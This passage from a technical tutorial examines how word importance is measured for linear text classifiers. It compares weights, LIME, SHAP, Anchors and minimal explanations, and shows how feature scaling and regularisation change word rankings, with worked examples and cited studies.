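The numerator subtracts the word's contribution, and the denominator rescales the remaining vector to length 1, so even a word with a weight of zero affects the score. If the weights in the example were 0 and 1, the score would be 0.8. Deleting the first word would raise it to 1.0, because rescaling would increase the second word's value from 0.8 to 1.

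### How LIME explains a text

LIME estimates the effect of each word by deleting words, so it needs only the classifier's outputs and works for classifiers that have no word weights. Mardaoui and Garreau set out the steps of its standard version for text:

1. Count the distinct words in the document. If there are d of them, choose a number between 1 and d at random, and then choose that many words at random.
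2. Delete every occurrence of the chosen words. If "good" appears ten times and is among them, all ten disappear. Repeat this to produce 5,000 shortened documents.
3. Run the classifier on each one and record its output, normally the probability of a class.
4. Give each shortened document a weight that is larger if fewer words are missing.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the presence or absence of each word. Its coefficients are the explanation.

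If a share t of the distinct words is missing, the weight in step 4 is

exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. With this value, a version that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02. The fit in step 5 uses a ridge penalty, but it has little effect with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, also limited the explanation to a fixed number of words, selected with the lasso before fitting the coefficients.

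For a linear classifier with 0/1 features, deleting a word subtracts exactly its weight from the score. If LIME were applied to the score of the review above, it would return +0.9, +0.2 and −1.8, apart from the slight effect of the penalty. The probability is harder to explain because deleting a word changes it by an amount that depends on which other words are left, and LIME has to summarise these effects in one coefficient.

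Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on sparse logistic regressions and decision trees trained on reviews of books and DVDs. Each classifier used at most ten features for any review, so the researchers already knew which words were important. On average, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those features. This shows that LIME finds the right words in simple cases, but not that it gives them the right weights.

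### What LIME returns for a linear classifier

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the sizes for a linear model on unit-length tf-idf vectors. They assumed that the bandwidth is very large, so that all shortened documents count equally, and that no single word accounts for much of the vector's length. The coefficient that LIME gives to word j is then approximately

1.36 × wⱼ × (tf-idf value of word j in the document)

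The factor is above 1 because of the rescaling. In the shortened documents that still contain word j, the tf-idf value of word j is on average about 1.22 times the original, because many other words are gone. In those that also contain a second given word, it is about 1.15 times. The regression combines these as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

The factor is the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words of a document in the same order as their contributions wⱼxⱼ. A word with a large weight but a small tf-idf value can rank low. In an experiment on a document with 29 distinct words, LIME's output closely matched the formula even at the default bandwidth.

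A small bandwidth can change the sign of a word's coefficient. In another experiment, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, with the same classifier and document. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. They also prove that LIME's coefficients stabilize as the number of shortened documents grows, but the number that guarantees this includes the factor e^(10/ν²), which is e^160 at the default bandwidth. The theorem therefore gives no practical assurance for 5,000 samples, although LIME may be much more stable than the theorem guarantees.

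The step-4 weights also separate LIME from Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee show that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values if each version of the document with k of its M words has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. For a document of four words, the formula gives a weight of 0.25 to each version with one or three words and 0.125 to each version with two. Nearly empty versions therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives the nearly empty ones little weight. The formula gives infinite weight to the full and the empty document, which forces the contributions to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two. LIME's coefficients need not add up to this difference.

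Aas and colleagues illustrate a further difference with a driver's predicted crash risk. Shapley values divide the gap between this driver's risk and the average for all drivers, while LIME uses the average for similar drivers. For LIME on text, the similar cases are shortened versions of the same document.

### The smallest set of words that changes the label

*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, by Martens and Provost, defines an explanation as a set of words whose removal from the document changes its predicted class, when removing only some of them does not. A list of contributions, by contrast, does not directly show which words the label depends on.

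For "a good film, but boring", the set is "boring" alone, because the score without it is +1.1. "A good film" also scores +1.1, and its set is "good" and "film" together. Removing "good", which contributes most of the score, still leaves +0.2. Removing both words leaves 0, which the classifier classifies as negative.

Trying every combination of words takes too long unless the document is short. Martens and Provost therefore start by removing each word separately. They take the removal that moved the score furthest towards the other class, try removing each remaining word along with it, and repeat. Whenever removing a set of words changes the class, they stop considering larger sets that include it.

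For a two-class linear model, this search is equivalent to sorting the words by wⱼxⱼ and removing them from the top until the class changes. It finds a set of the smallest possible size because no k words lower the score by more than the k words with the largest contributions. If removing those k words does not change the class, removing any other k words will not change it either.

The proof assumes that removing a word only subtracts its contribution from the score, which can fail when the remaining vector is rescaled to unit length. Let the vector again be (0.6, 0.8), with weights of 1.3 and 1 and a bias of −1.1. The contributions are 0.78 and 0.80, and the score is 0.48. Removing the second word, which has the larger contribution, and rescaling gives a score of 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2, so the document stays positive. Removing the first word instead gives 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, which changes the label.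 This problem does not arise when the bias is zero, because rescaling then cannot change the sign of the score.

Martens and Provost applied the method to 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, for a firm that helps advertisers avoid such pages. Their linear SVM had a vocabulary of 73,730 words and classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly. One explanation included the seemingly harmless words "welcome" and "enter", which can indicate adult content because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

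They also tested how well the global ranking could replace these explanations, counting a page as explained if the top-ranked words included every word of at least one explanation for it. Explaining half of the test pages took more than 2,000 top-ranked words. The word "porn" ranked below 700th. Each explanation was short, often about a dozen words, so the list had to be long mainly because the words that determined the label differed from page to page.

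A page may be assigned to the default class because it has none of the words that would count against that class. Deleting words from the page can't explain such a label, but measuring each word's contribution relative to the average document can at least identify the missing words.

Deletion can also produce text unlike anything in the training data. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, look for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the average prediction by a chosen share, 15% by default. One version of their method replaces each removed word with a random word of the same part of speech and, if the word expresses a sentiment, the opposite sentiment. The result looks more like ordinary text, but the change in score now includes the effect of the new word. In "a good film", deleting "good" lowers the invented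 classifier's score by 0.9, while replacing it with "boring" lowers it by 2.7, and two thirds of that drop comes from adding "boring".

### Words that are enough to fix the label

One can also look for features that settle the label whatever values the others take. Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, give an example with two features, each between 0 and 1, and the score

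s = −0.8x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.05

The second feature ranks higher by weight, but the first can still determine the label of a particular case. A case with x₁ = 0.0526 and x₂ = 0.3 scores 0.61 and is positive. The low value of x₁ is enough to make it positive, because the score would still be 0.008 if x₂ fell to 0. The value of x₂ is not enough, because the score would be −0.15 if x₁ were 1.

The contributions wⱼxⱼ don't show how each feature's value compares with its average. They are −0.04 for the first feature and +0.6 for the second, so the first appears to count slightly against the positive class. If both features average 0.5, the contributions measured from the average are +0.36 and −0.40, so only the first feature favours the positive class.

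For "a good film, but boring", the same test gives an explanation made of two facts, the presence of "boring" and the absence of "superb". Together they guarantee a negative label, because the score can then be at most −0.7. No smaller set of facts is enough. A review containing "boring" could still score +1.7 if it had all four words. The absence of "superb" is half of the explanation even though the word contributes nothing to the score by one measure and −0.02 by the other.

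Rocha Filho and colleagues express the classifier as logical constraints and search for a minimal set of words whose presence or absence guarantees the classification. For text, this guarantee is stronger than most readers need because it covers every combination of the other words, including documents that nobody would write. With a large vocabulary, it could also require a long list of words that must stay absent.

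The Anchors method looks for the shortest set of words in the document that keeps the label the same in at least 95% of altered versions. It creates these versions by giving each of the other words a 50% chance of being replaced by a placeholder. Because Anchors never adds a word, "boring" alone is an anchor for the review above.

LIME and Anchors both highlight a few words in a document, but *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) found that they often highlight different words, even for logistic models. In one model, "good" had a weight of +5, "love" had −1 and all other words had 0. LIME gave non-zero coefficients to both words, while Anchors returned only "good", which was enough to keep the review positive.

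Repeating a word can also make it drop out of an anchor. Lopardo and Garreau used a classifier that labels a text positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For the sentence "Food is very very very very good!", the anchor contained both words, but adding a fifth "very" removed that word from the anchor. Anchors replaces each copy independently, so the probability that at least one of four copies survives is 93.75%, just under the 95% threshold. With five copies it is 96.9%, so the anchor no longer needs to include "very". LIME deletes all copies together and has no such threshold.

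For a logistic model, the products wⱼxⱼ rank the words of a document unambiguously, so Lopardo and Garreau scored Anchors and LIME against that ranking. They compared the words in each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words, dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in either. Anchors averaged 0.67 on short restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on film reviews. LIME did better, but the comparison favours it because its coefficients estimate the size of each word's effect, while an anchor needs only enough words to preserve the predicted label and can leave out a word with a large contribution.

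## Do explanations of single documents add up to the same ranking?

One can build a global ranking by explaining each document separately and averaging each word's contributions. Even for a linear classifier, this ranking depends on the averaging method and usually differs from the ranking by weight.

### Four ways to summarise contributions

A plain average lets positive and negative contributions cancel. When one measures contributions from the average document, they cancel completely, and every word averages exactly zero. The usual summary is therefore the mean of the absolute values. For a word that occurs in a share p of the documents, with a feature that records only presence or absence, this mean is

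|w| × p, measured from an empty document

2 × |w| × p(1 − p), measured from the average document

The second formula combines two groups of documents. The contribution has size |w|(1 − p) in the share p of documents that contain the word, and |w|p in the remaining share 1 − p.

The table gives these means for the invented sentiment classifier, along with two other summaries. The last column counts the reviews in which the word's contribution, measured from an empty document, is the largest.

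| Word | Mean over reviews containing it | Mean over all reviews, from an empty one | Mean over all reviews, from the average one | Largest contribution in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.4 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 1% of reviews |
| boring | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.171 | 5% |
| good | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.378 | 28% |
| film | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.096 | 40% |

Each column puts the words in a different order. The first is the absolute weight, which measures how far a word moves the score of a review that contains it. The second measures how much the word moves scores across the whole collection, and "good" comes first because 30% of reviews contain it. The third measures how much the word makes scores differ between reviews. "Film" drops below "boring" there because it raises the score of most reviews by the same amount, and a word found in every review would get zero whatever its weight. The last column measures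 how often a word is the main influence on a score. It exactly reverses the order of the weights, because "film" is often the only one of the four words in a review.

By default, the SHAP software library ranks features by mean absolute contribution. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared this default with three alternatives on tabular data. One model used census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by the default measure, with a mean of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But working hours were among the three most influential features for 34% of people, and capital gains for only 20%. Capital losses ranked eighth by the default measure but second by the range of their contributions (the largest minus the smallest), because a few people had extreme losses.

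In a linear text classifier with 0/1 features, the range equals the absolute weight, so it is less informative. Okeson and colleagues also tried a "typical range", from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which ignores outliers. In such a classifier, the typical range is zero for every word that occurs in fewer than 5% of documents, which includes most of a normal vocabulary.

All ten developers whom Okeson and colleagues first interviewed used the default ranking somewhere in their work. Seven of them later saw all four rankings of one model and generally became less sure what the model had learned. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this effect because they considered the default ranking too simple, but the developers worried about how long comparing rankings would take.

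An average can also hide variation in a single word's contribution across documents. A linear classifier with 0/1 features has no such variation, because a word adds the same amount to the score of every review that contains it. In other models, a word's contribution can change from text to text. Bracamonte, Hidano and colleagues, in *Feature-level Approach for the Evaluation of Text Classification Models*, therefore plotted a word's contribution in every document where it occurs. Their example was a neural network that classified film reviews with 88.9% accuracy. "Women" was among its top negative words, and the plot showed that most occurrences counted against the review. Replacing "people" with "women" in a short test sentence changed the predicted label from positive to negative.

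### Averaging within a class

Contributions keep their signs if one averages them only over the documents of one class. Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, used this method to find words that characterise a class. They trained a linear SVM on tf-idf features, multiplied each document's values by the weights for its class, and added up the products over all documents in the class. (They also spread the bias equally over all words, which does not affect the order.)

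They chose not to rank words by weight because a classifier can give a large weight to a word that clearly identifies a class but occurs in too few documents to represent the class as a whole. By this standard, "superb" represents positive reviews poorly, since only 1% of all reviews contain it.

Horn and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 paragraphs from research papers about ten types of cancer. One SVM identified the type of cancer with 95% accuracy, and another identified the part of the paper, such as the methods or the discussion, with 89.8% accuracy. The top words included many references to tables and figures for results paragraphs, and "our study" for discussion paragraphs. The method also identified words that counted against a class, such as "breast cancer" for papers on lung cancer.

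Ranking words by their summed contributions can lead to the opposite mistake from ranking by weight. "Patients" does not help to distinguish one type of cancer from another, and its weight for lung cancer was low, but it still ranked fairly high because its tf-idf values were large. Horn and colleagues got better overviews of a collection from a score that needs no classifier and compares the share of documents in one class that contain a word with the shares in the other classes. They recommended the SVM contributions for understanding the classifier's decisions.

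### From LIME explanations to a global list

Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted to choose a few documents whose explanations would together give a user a good idea of the classifier. Their method, called submodular pick, first gives each word a global importance:

Iⱼ = √(Σ |Wᵢⱼ|)

Here Wᵢⱼ is LIME's coefficient for word j in document i, and the sum runs over all documents. The coverage of a set of documents is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. Finding the set with the greatest coverage would take too long, so the program adds one document at a time, always the one that increases coverage most.

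In 1,000 reviews scored by the invented classifier, the four sums would be about 270 for "good", 120 for "film", 90 for "boring" and 24 for "superb", with square roots of 16.4, 11.0, 9.5 and 4.9. Unless one review contains all four words, the first choice is a review with "good", "film" and "boring", which has a coverage of 36.9. Another review with only these words would add no coverage, so the second choice must contain "superb". A rare word can therefore get an example even if it ranks last.

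Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, examined LIME's importance formula, which adds up a word's coefficients over all its occurrences. Common words such as "the" and "and" can therefore rank high even if each coefficient is tiny. They proposed two alternatives. The first divides the sum of a word's absolute coefficients by the number of documents in which its coefficient is non-zero. If the classifier is linear with 0/1 features and the coefficients match its score, the result is the absolute value of the word's weight. The second keeps LIME's formula but lowers the importance of words whose coefficients are spread over several classes.

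They compared the rankings on two neural networks, one that classifies the sentiment of short sentences and one that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They removed each document's globally highest-ranked words one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Removing words by LIME's importance lowered the probability only slightly more than removing them at random, and no more for the first few words. Both alternatives lowered it clearly more than LIME's importance did. The plain average did slightly better on sentiment, and the version that takes account of classes did better on the newsgroups.

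A later paper, *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023), reached nearly the opposite result for the plain average. It combined explanations from Anchors, the method that looks for words sufficient to keep a label, by counting how often each word was an anchor and how often it was not. The average, the share of a word's occurrences that are anchors, was the worst of the main rankings compared. A word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets the highest possible value. For reviews of home products, the top of this ranking included "castle", "boys", "visited" and "wars". The square-root formula gave "great", "love", "best" and "good", followed by "and", "my" and "I".

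The results conflict largely because the tests differ. Van der Linden and colleagues removed each document's own highest-ranked words, so a rare word at the top of the ranking did no harm in documents that lacked it. Mor and colleagues removed the same 20 words from all documents, so each rare word took up a place on the list while affecting few documents. The invented classifier shows the same difference. In a review that contains only "film" and "boring", ranking by weight correctly removes "boring" first, while ranking by mean contribution removes "film". But if only one word can be deleted from the whole collection, deleting "good" changes the scores by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.024 for "superb".

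Mor and colleagues also proposed a compromise. With their default setting, a word's score before smoothing is

2 × (its share of all anchors) − (its share of all other word occurrences)

Suppose "the" makes up 3% of the anchors and 5% of the other occurrences, while "broke" makes up 1.5% of the anchors and 0.1% of the other occurrences. "The" scores 1% and "broke" scores 2.9%, although "the" is an anchor twice as often. In the removal test, this score did about as well as the square-root formula, and the lists it produced contained fewer function words. The results were consistent for logistic regression and two neural networks.

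They then tested whether the listed words influenced the classifier by adding one sentence to every document with the opposite label and measuring the drop in accuracy. A sentence saying that people should "support" others more caused a drop of 62%, while the same sentence with "back" instead of "support" caused a drop of 1%. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on words in the list, although they picked the example sentences by hand.

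*ExplainReduce* (2025) avoids averaging by reducing a large collection of local explanations to a small set of simple models that together serve as a global explanation.

### Weights and SHAP values on news articles

A difference between weights and average contributions does not necessarily mean that one of them is wrong. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers compared the two for a logistic regression that separated reliable from unreliable news using tf-idf values for single words, word pairs and word triples. Each article took its label from the outlet that published it, so the classifier could succeed by recognising outlets. Its accuracy was 83.8% when the same outlets appeared in the training and test data, and 74.5% when they did not.

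Bašić and colleagues ranked the features by weight and by mean absolute SHAP value. The two rankings agreed most closely on the top 17 features, sharing ten. When the lists were extended past the top 46, they shared only 35% to 40% of their features. The ranking by weight included many names of outlets, such as "tass" (the Russian news agency) in third place, "ap" in seventh and "natural news" in ninth. By SHAP value, "tass" was 30th and the other two were not in the top 50. Of the 32 features that were in the top 50 only by SHAP value, 20 consisted of function words. One of these was "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight.

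Both rankings can be correct descriptions of the same classifier, although Bašić and colleagues concluded that SHAP may not be suitable for text. The formula for linear models predicts this kind of disagreement between rankings. "The" occurs in almost every article, with a tf-idf value that differs from one to the next, so even with a small weight it makes a small contribution in thousands of articles. An outlet's name makes a large contribution in a few articles and almost none in the rest.

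They also noticed that the same word could be the strongest evidence for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another, and called this impossible. But SHAP measures contributions from an average, so a word's contribution can change sign between articles. It could not if contributions were measured from an empty document.

Still, someone looking for signs that the classifier had learned to recognise outlets would have found them quickly in the weights but could easily have missed them in the SHAP ranking.

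### How far do methods agree on one document?

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, measured how often different models and explanation methods select the same words. They used 12,000 Yelp reviews, single sentences labelled by sentiment (SST), and 1,200 genuine and deceptive hotel reviews. On each collection they trained five models: linear SVMs with the L2 and L1 penalties, XGBoost (a combination of many decision trees), an LSTM (a neural network that reads a text word by word) and BERT. BERT was the most accurate on all three, with 95.5% on Yelp, 92.2% on SST and 90.9% on the hotel reviews, compared with 92.3%, 80.8% and 86.3% for the L2 SVM.

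For each model, they compared LIME and SHAP with a built-in measure of importance: absolute weight for the SVMs, reduction in training loss for XGBoost, and attention for the two neural networks. Attention values determine how much each word counts when the network combines information from the text. To compare two explanations of the same document, they took the top k words from each and divided the number of shared words by the total number of distinct words in the two lists. The largest k was 10, or 5 for the single sentences.

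One of their examples is a positive Yelp review of a burrito restaurant. The L2 SVM's top ten words by absolute weight include "sauce", "seating" and "park", while LIME's top ten for the same SVM include "the", "and" and "you". Both lists contain "even", "always", "fresh", "quick" and "favorite", so they share five of 15 distinct words, an overlap of 0.33.

The overlap between models followed a few consistent patterns:

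- By built-in importance, the two SVMs agreed most closely. Whichever method supplied the explanations, the SVM and XGBoost agreed more with each other than with the neural networks. On SST, the built-in top one or two words of XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than random choices would have.
- LIME and SHAP made different models look more alike than the built-in measures did, and LIME had the stronger effect.
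- For a single model, LIME and SHAP did not consistently agree more with each other than with the built-in measure. Agreement between methods was lowest for the neural networks.

Lai and colleagues expected two models to select more similar words when they predicted the same label. This was generally true on SST, but not on the hotel reviews or for LIME on Yelp. So two models can agree on a label while relying on different words.

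The overlap was also not greatest for small k, although they had expected the methods to agree at least on the most important words. As k grew, the overlap mostly rose on SST, rose or stayed level on Yelp, and showed no clear trend on the hotel reviews. Longer documents usually had less overlap, especially for large k. This is partly due to chance, because two random lists of ten words share five on average if the document has 20 different words, but only one if it has 100.

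As Lai and colleagues point out, the built-in rankings included only words present in the document. The SVM's list for the burrito review is therefore a selection from its global ranking. The study compares local explanations with one another, which limits what it can show about global rankings.

Second, the linear SVM did not produce probabilities, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME the value 0.999 for one label and 0.001 for the other. LIME could then detect a word's effect only when deleting words changed the label. In "a good film", the label stays positive as long as either "good" or "film" remains, so LIME would give both words the same coefficient despite their different weights. This loss of information may explain much of the low agreement between LIME and the SVM's weights, and LIME might have agreed with them much more closely if it had been given the SVM's real-valued score.

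### Do the words help people?

Explanations may help people judge documents even if the methods disagree. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. A linear SVM did this with 87% accuracy. Each form of help went to a separate group of 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. Workers who were shown important words saw the ten words in the review with the largest absolute weights. A heatmap marked words with larger weights in a darker colour. Neither display showed which label a word supported.

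| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar training reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and the statement that the machine is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting words without showing the predicted label improved participants' accuracy only slightly. Even this gain may have come from the three training examples that everyone saw first. One of these was a deceptive review in which the word "my" was highlighted many times, and one participant reported looking for the same pattern.

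The heatmap helped much more when shown with the predicted label, but it may have worked mainly by persuading people to accept the label. Anyone who accepted every label would have been right 87% of the time, and no group came close to that. People followed the label in 78.7% of cases with the real heatmap and in 73.4% with a heatmap of randomly chosen words. Even the random heatmap raised trust significantly above the level for the label alone. The real weights therefore had some effect of their own, but people who saw the real heatmap were not significantly more likely to accept correct labels than incorrect ones.

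A global list may be more useful when the task is to understand the classifier. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) also used genuine and fake hotel reviews, but asked people to predict a model's output and to edit reviews so that the model became less confident. With a linear bag-of-words model, people who saw its weights in a training phase later reduced its confidence more than people who saw no explanation. With BERT, popular local explanations gave no such advantage, but people could manipulate BERT effectively after seeing the global word weights of a linear model trained to imitate it. To edit well, people need to know which words to add as well as which to remove, and an explanation of one review covers only the words already in it.

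More recent work compares highlighted words with explanations in sentences. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then used the answers to instruct a language model to explain a classifier's decisions in terms such as contradictions and awkward grammar. In a test, 166 people compared these explanations with highlighted words on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (sentences much better). The average scores were +1.33 for satisfaction, +1.31 for understandability and +1.22 for trust. One participant wanted a short note beside each highlighted word explaining why it mattered.

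These ratings measure what people preferred, not whether they judged reviews more accurately or understood the classifier better. Satisfaction and understandability ratings had a correlation of 0.99, so the two scales may mostly reflect one general preference. A fluent explanation based on how people recognise fake reviews can also convince readers even when the classifier relied on something else.

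## How does the scaling of features change the ranking?

A ranking by weight compares the effects of one-unit changes, so it depends on the units of each feature. Changing a feature's units after training and adjusting its weight to match leaves the classifier the same but can move the feature in the ranking. Changing the units before training usually changes the classifier too, because features with small values need larger weights to have the same effect, and the penalty on large weights therefore affects them more.

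### The same classifier in different units

Multiplying a feature by c and dividing its weight by c leaves the product wⱼxⱼ as it was, and with it every score. Zien and colleagues point out that one can therefore change the apparent importance of a feature arbitrarily without altering any prediction. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, gives a formula for a car's horsepower that shows how easily this happens:

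horsepower = 2.466 × top speed − 13.13 × length + 0.063 × displacement − 206.9

When speed is in miles per hour, length in metres and engine displacement in cubic centimetres, length has the largest coefficient in magnitude and displacement the smallest. Measuring length in millimetres and displacement in litres changes their coefficients to −0.013 and 63, which reverses the order of the three features but leaves the predictions unchanged.

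Features that record the presence of a word all have the same unit, but a feature such as document length has a different one. Suppose the invented sentiment classifier has a fifth feature, the number of words in the review. Its weight is +0.002, so it ranks last. If the length is measured in thousands of words instead, the weight becomes +2 and the feature ranks second, behind "superb".

The idf factor has the same effect on words, since it multiplies every value of a word by the same constant. The table is based on 1,000 reviews and scikit-learn's default idf formula, without scaling to unit length. Both columns of weights describe the same classifier.

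| Word | Weight with 0/1 features | idf | Weight with 0/1 features × idf |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +2.4 | 5.51 | +0.44 |
| boring | −1.8 | 3.98 | −0.45 |
| good | +0.9 | 2.20 | +0.41 |
| film | +0.2 | 1.51 | +0.13 |

With idf, "boring" ranks first and the top three words are nearly tied. Scaling does not change the contributions wⱼxⱼ, because the constant cancels in the product.

### How the penalty makes scale matter

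The simplest case of rescaling before training is ridge regression with one feature. Training looks for the weight w that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)² + λw²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is w = Sxy / (Sxx + λ), where Sxy = Σ xᵢyᵢ and Sxx = Σ xᵢ².

Now replace x by cx and let v be the weight that training gives to the new feature. Its effect per unit of the original feature is w = cv, the effective weight. The errors depend only on w, but the penalty is λv² = λw²/c². The solution is therefore

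w = Sxy / (Sxx + λ/c²)

Multiplying the feature by c has the same effect as dividing the penalty on its effective weight by c². If Sxy, Sxx and λ all equal 10, the weight without a penalty would be 1. With the penalty, the results are:

| c | Weight in the trained model (v) | Effective weight (cv) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.99 |

The learned weight is 0.099 in both the first and last rows, although the feature has a hundred times more effect on the predictions in the last. The formula for w holds only for squared error, but the substitution in the penalty works for any loss, including those of logistic regression and the SVM.

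The L1 penalty behaves similarly, except that it can remove the feature. If the penalty is λ|w| and the error term is half the sum of squared errors, the effective weight in the same example is 0.9 for c = 10 and exactly 0 for c = 1 or c = 0.1.

### Rare words

A feature that records only presence or absence has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the share of documents that contain the word. Rare words therefore have a small spread, and the penalty shrinks their weights more. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive the size of this effect for uncorrelated features and a model with a bias term. If there is no noise, ridge regression on n documents keeps this share of a word's true weight:

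np(1 − p) / (np(1 − p) + λ)

The next table shows the formula's results for 1,000 reviews with λ = 10. The last two columns show the results when each feature is first multiplied by its idf or divided by its standard deviation.

| Word | Share of reviews | 0/1 features | Multiplied by idf | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1% | 50% | 97% | 99% |
| boring | 5% | 83% | 99% | 99% |
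| good | 30% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| film | 60% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

Some of the improvement comes from both kinds of scaling making all the features larger, which weakens the penalty overall, but the differences between words matter more. If the true weights were those of the invented classifier, training on 0/1 features would shrink "superb" from 2.4 to 1.2 and "boring" only from −1.8 to −1.5, so "boring" would rank first. Multiplying by idf removes most of the disadvantage to "superb". Without a penalty or scaling to unit length, idf would not change this model's predictions, because training would divide each weight by the word's idf.

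Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the ridge penalty treat all words alike. Larsson and Wallin show that the lasso requires division by the variance instead. For 1,000 reviews with unscaled features and λ = 10, the lasso reduces the absolute weight of a word found in 1% of reviews by 1.01, but that of a word found in 60% by only 0.04.

These differences also appear in real data. Larsson and Wallin trained the lasso on four datasets, once after standardising the features (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value, which leaves 0/1 features as they are. They chose the penalty strength separately for each scaling. In w1a, a dataset of keywords on web pages, two of the five features with the largest coefficients after standardising had a coefficient of exactly zero with the other scaling,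 and another's coefficient fell from 1.4 to 0.08. In a dataset on chemical compounds, the top five features after standardising all had coefficients of zero with the other scaling.

Shrinking rare features can be deliberate. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) describes RuleFit, which fits a lasso to yes/no rules such as "aged 18 to 33 and renting". RuleFit leaves the rules unscaled so that the penalty falls more heavily on those that apply to very few or nearly all cases. The coefficient of such a rule depends on few training cases, so shrinking it makes the model less variable.

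Larsson and Wallin simulated data with 1,000 binary features, 20 of which had a true coefficient of 1. Across those 20, the share of ones rose from 50% to 99%. (With a bias term, a feature present in 99% of cases behaves like one present in 1%.) Without scaling, the estimate for the most unbalanced feature was consistently zero. Scaling reduced this bias, but the estimates for unbalanced features varied more between simulations. The scaling that gave the lowest prediction error differed across three real datasets, so they suggest choosing it by validation, like the strength of the penalty. That is sensible for prediction, but a word's rank can then depend on a setting chosen without considering interpretation.

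### Counts, logarithms and unit length

Some choices in preparing text, such as replacing presence with counts, do more than multiply each feature by a constant, so no adjustment of the weights can reproduce the old classifier. With counts, a word's weight measures the effect of one more occurrence. An often repeated word has a larger spread as a count than as a 0/1 feature, so the penalty limits its effect less.

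Accuracy can change considerably as well. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan classified 700 positive and 700 negative film reviews using 16,165 word features. An SVM classified 72.8% of the reviews correctly with word counts and 82.9% when the features recorded only whether each word was present. Naive Bayes classified 78.7% correctly with counts and 81.0% with presence. They note that earlier work on naive Bayes had found counts more accurate than presence for classification by topic.

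The SVM used vectors scaled to unit length, which may explain part of the larger gap. With counts, repeating an uninformative word reduces the scaled values of all the other words. If a review contains "the" 20 times and 200 other words once each, including "superb", its count vector has a length of √600 before scaling, so "superb" gets a value of 0.041. With presence, the length is √201 and the value is 0.071.

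Many systems use the logarithm of the count as a compromise. *Learning to Weight for Text Classification* (Moreo Fernández, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2019) explains that a rise from one occurrence to three should matter more than a rise from 11 to 13. It also notes that when vectors are scaled to unit length, repeating a document's text changes the scaled values. If a document contains one word once and another four times, the formula 1 + log(count) gives scaled values of 0.39 and 0.92. Adding a second copy of the text changes them to 0.48 and 0.88, whereas raw counts would give the same scaled values for both versions.

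Scaling to unit length also makes the values smaller. In a review with 100 different words of equal tf-idf value, each value becomes 0.1. The weights must then be about ten times as large as with 0/1 features to produce the same scores, which makes the penalty on them about a hundred times as large. A value of C that works for 0/1 features can therefore be far too strict for unit-length vectors. A word also has more effect in a short review than in a long one, because each review's vector is divided by its own length.

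Some systems replace idf with a factor computed from the labels, such as information gain. Moreo Fernández and colleagues report that such factors have not consistently improved accuracy. These factors also make the weights harder to interpret, since the value of a word's feature already includes part of the word's association with the class. Information gain, its cube and its cube root all rank the words in the same order, but each would produce a different classifier with different weights.

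### Standardised weights

A common remedy is to multiply the absolute value of each weight by the standard deviation of its feature:

standardised weight = |wⱼ| × sd(xⱼ)

Changing the units of a feature multiplies one factor by c and divides the other by c, so the product stays the same. For a feature that records presence or absence, the formula becomes |wⱼ| × √(p(1 − p)), which is also the importance that Friedman and Popescu assign to a rule in RuleFit. For the invented classifier it gives:

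| Word | Weight | Standard deviation | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +0.9 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
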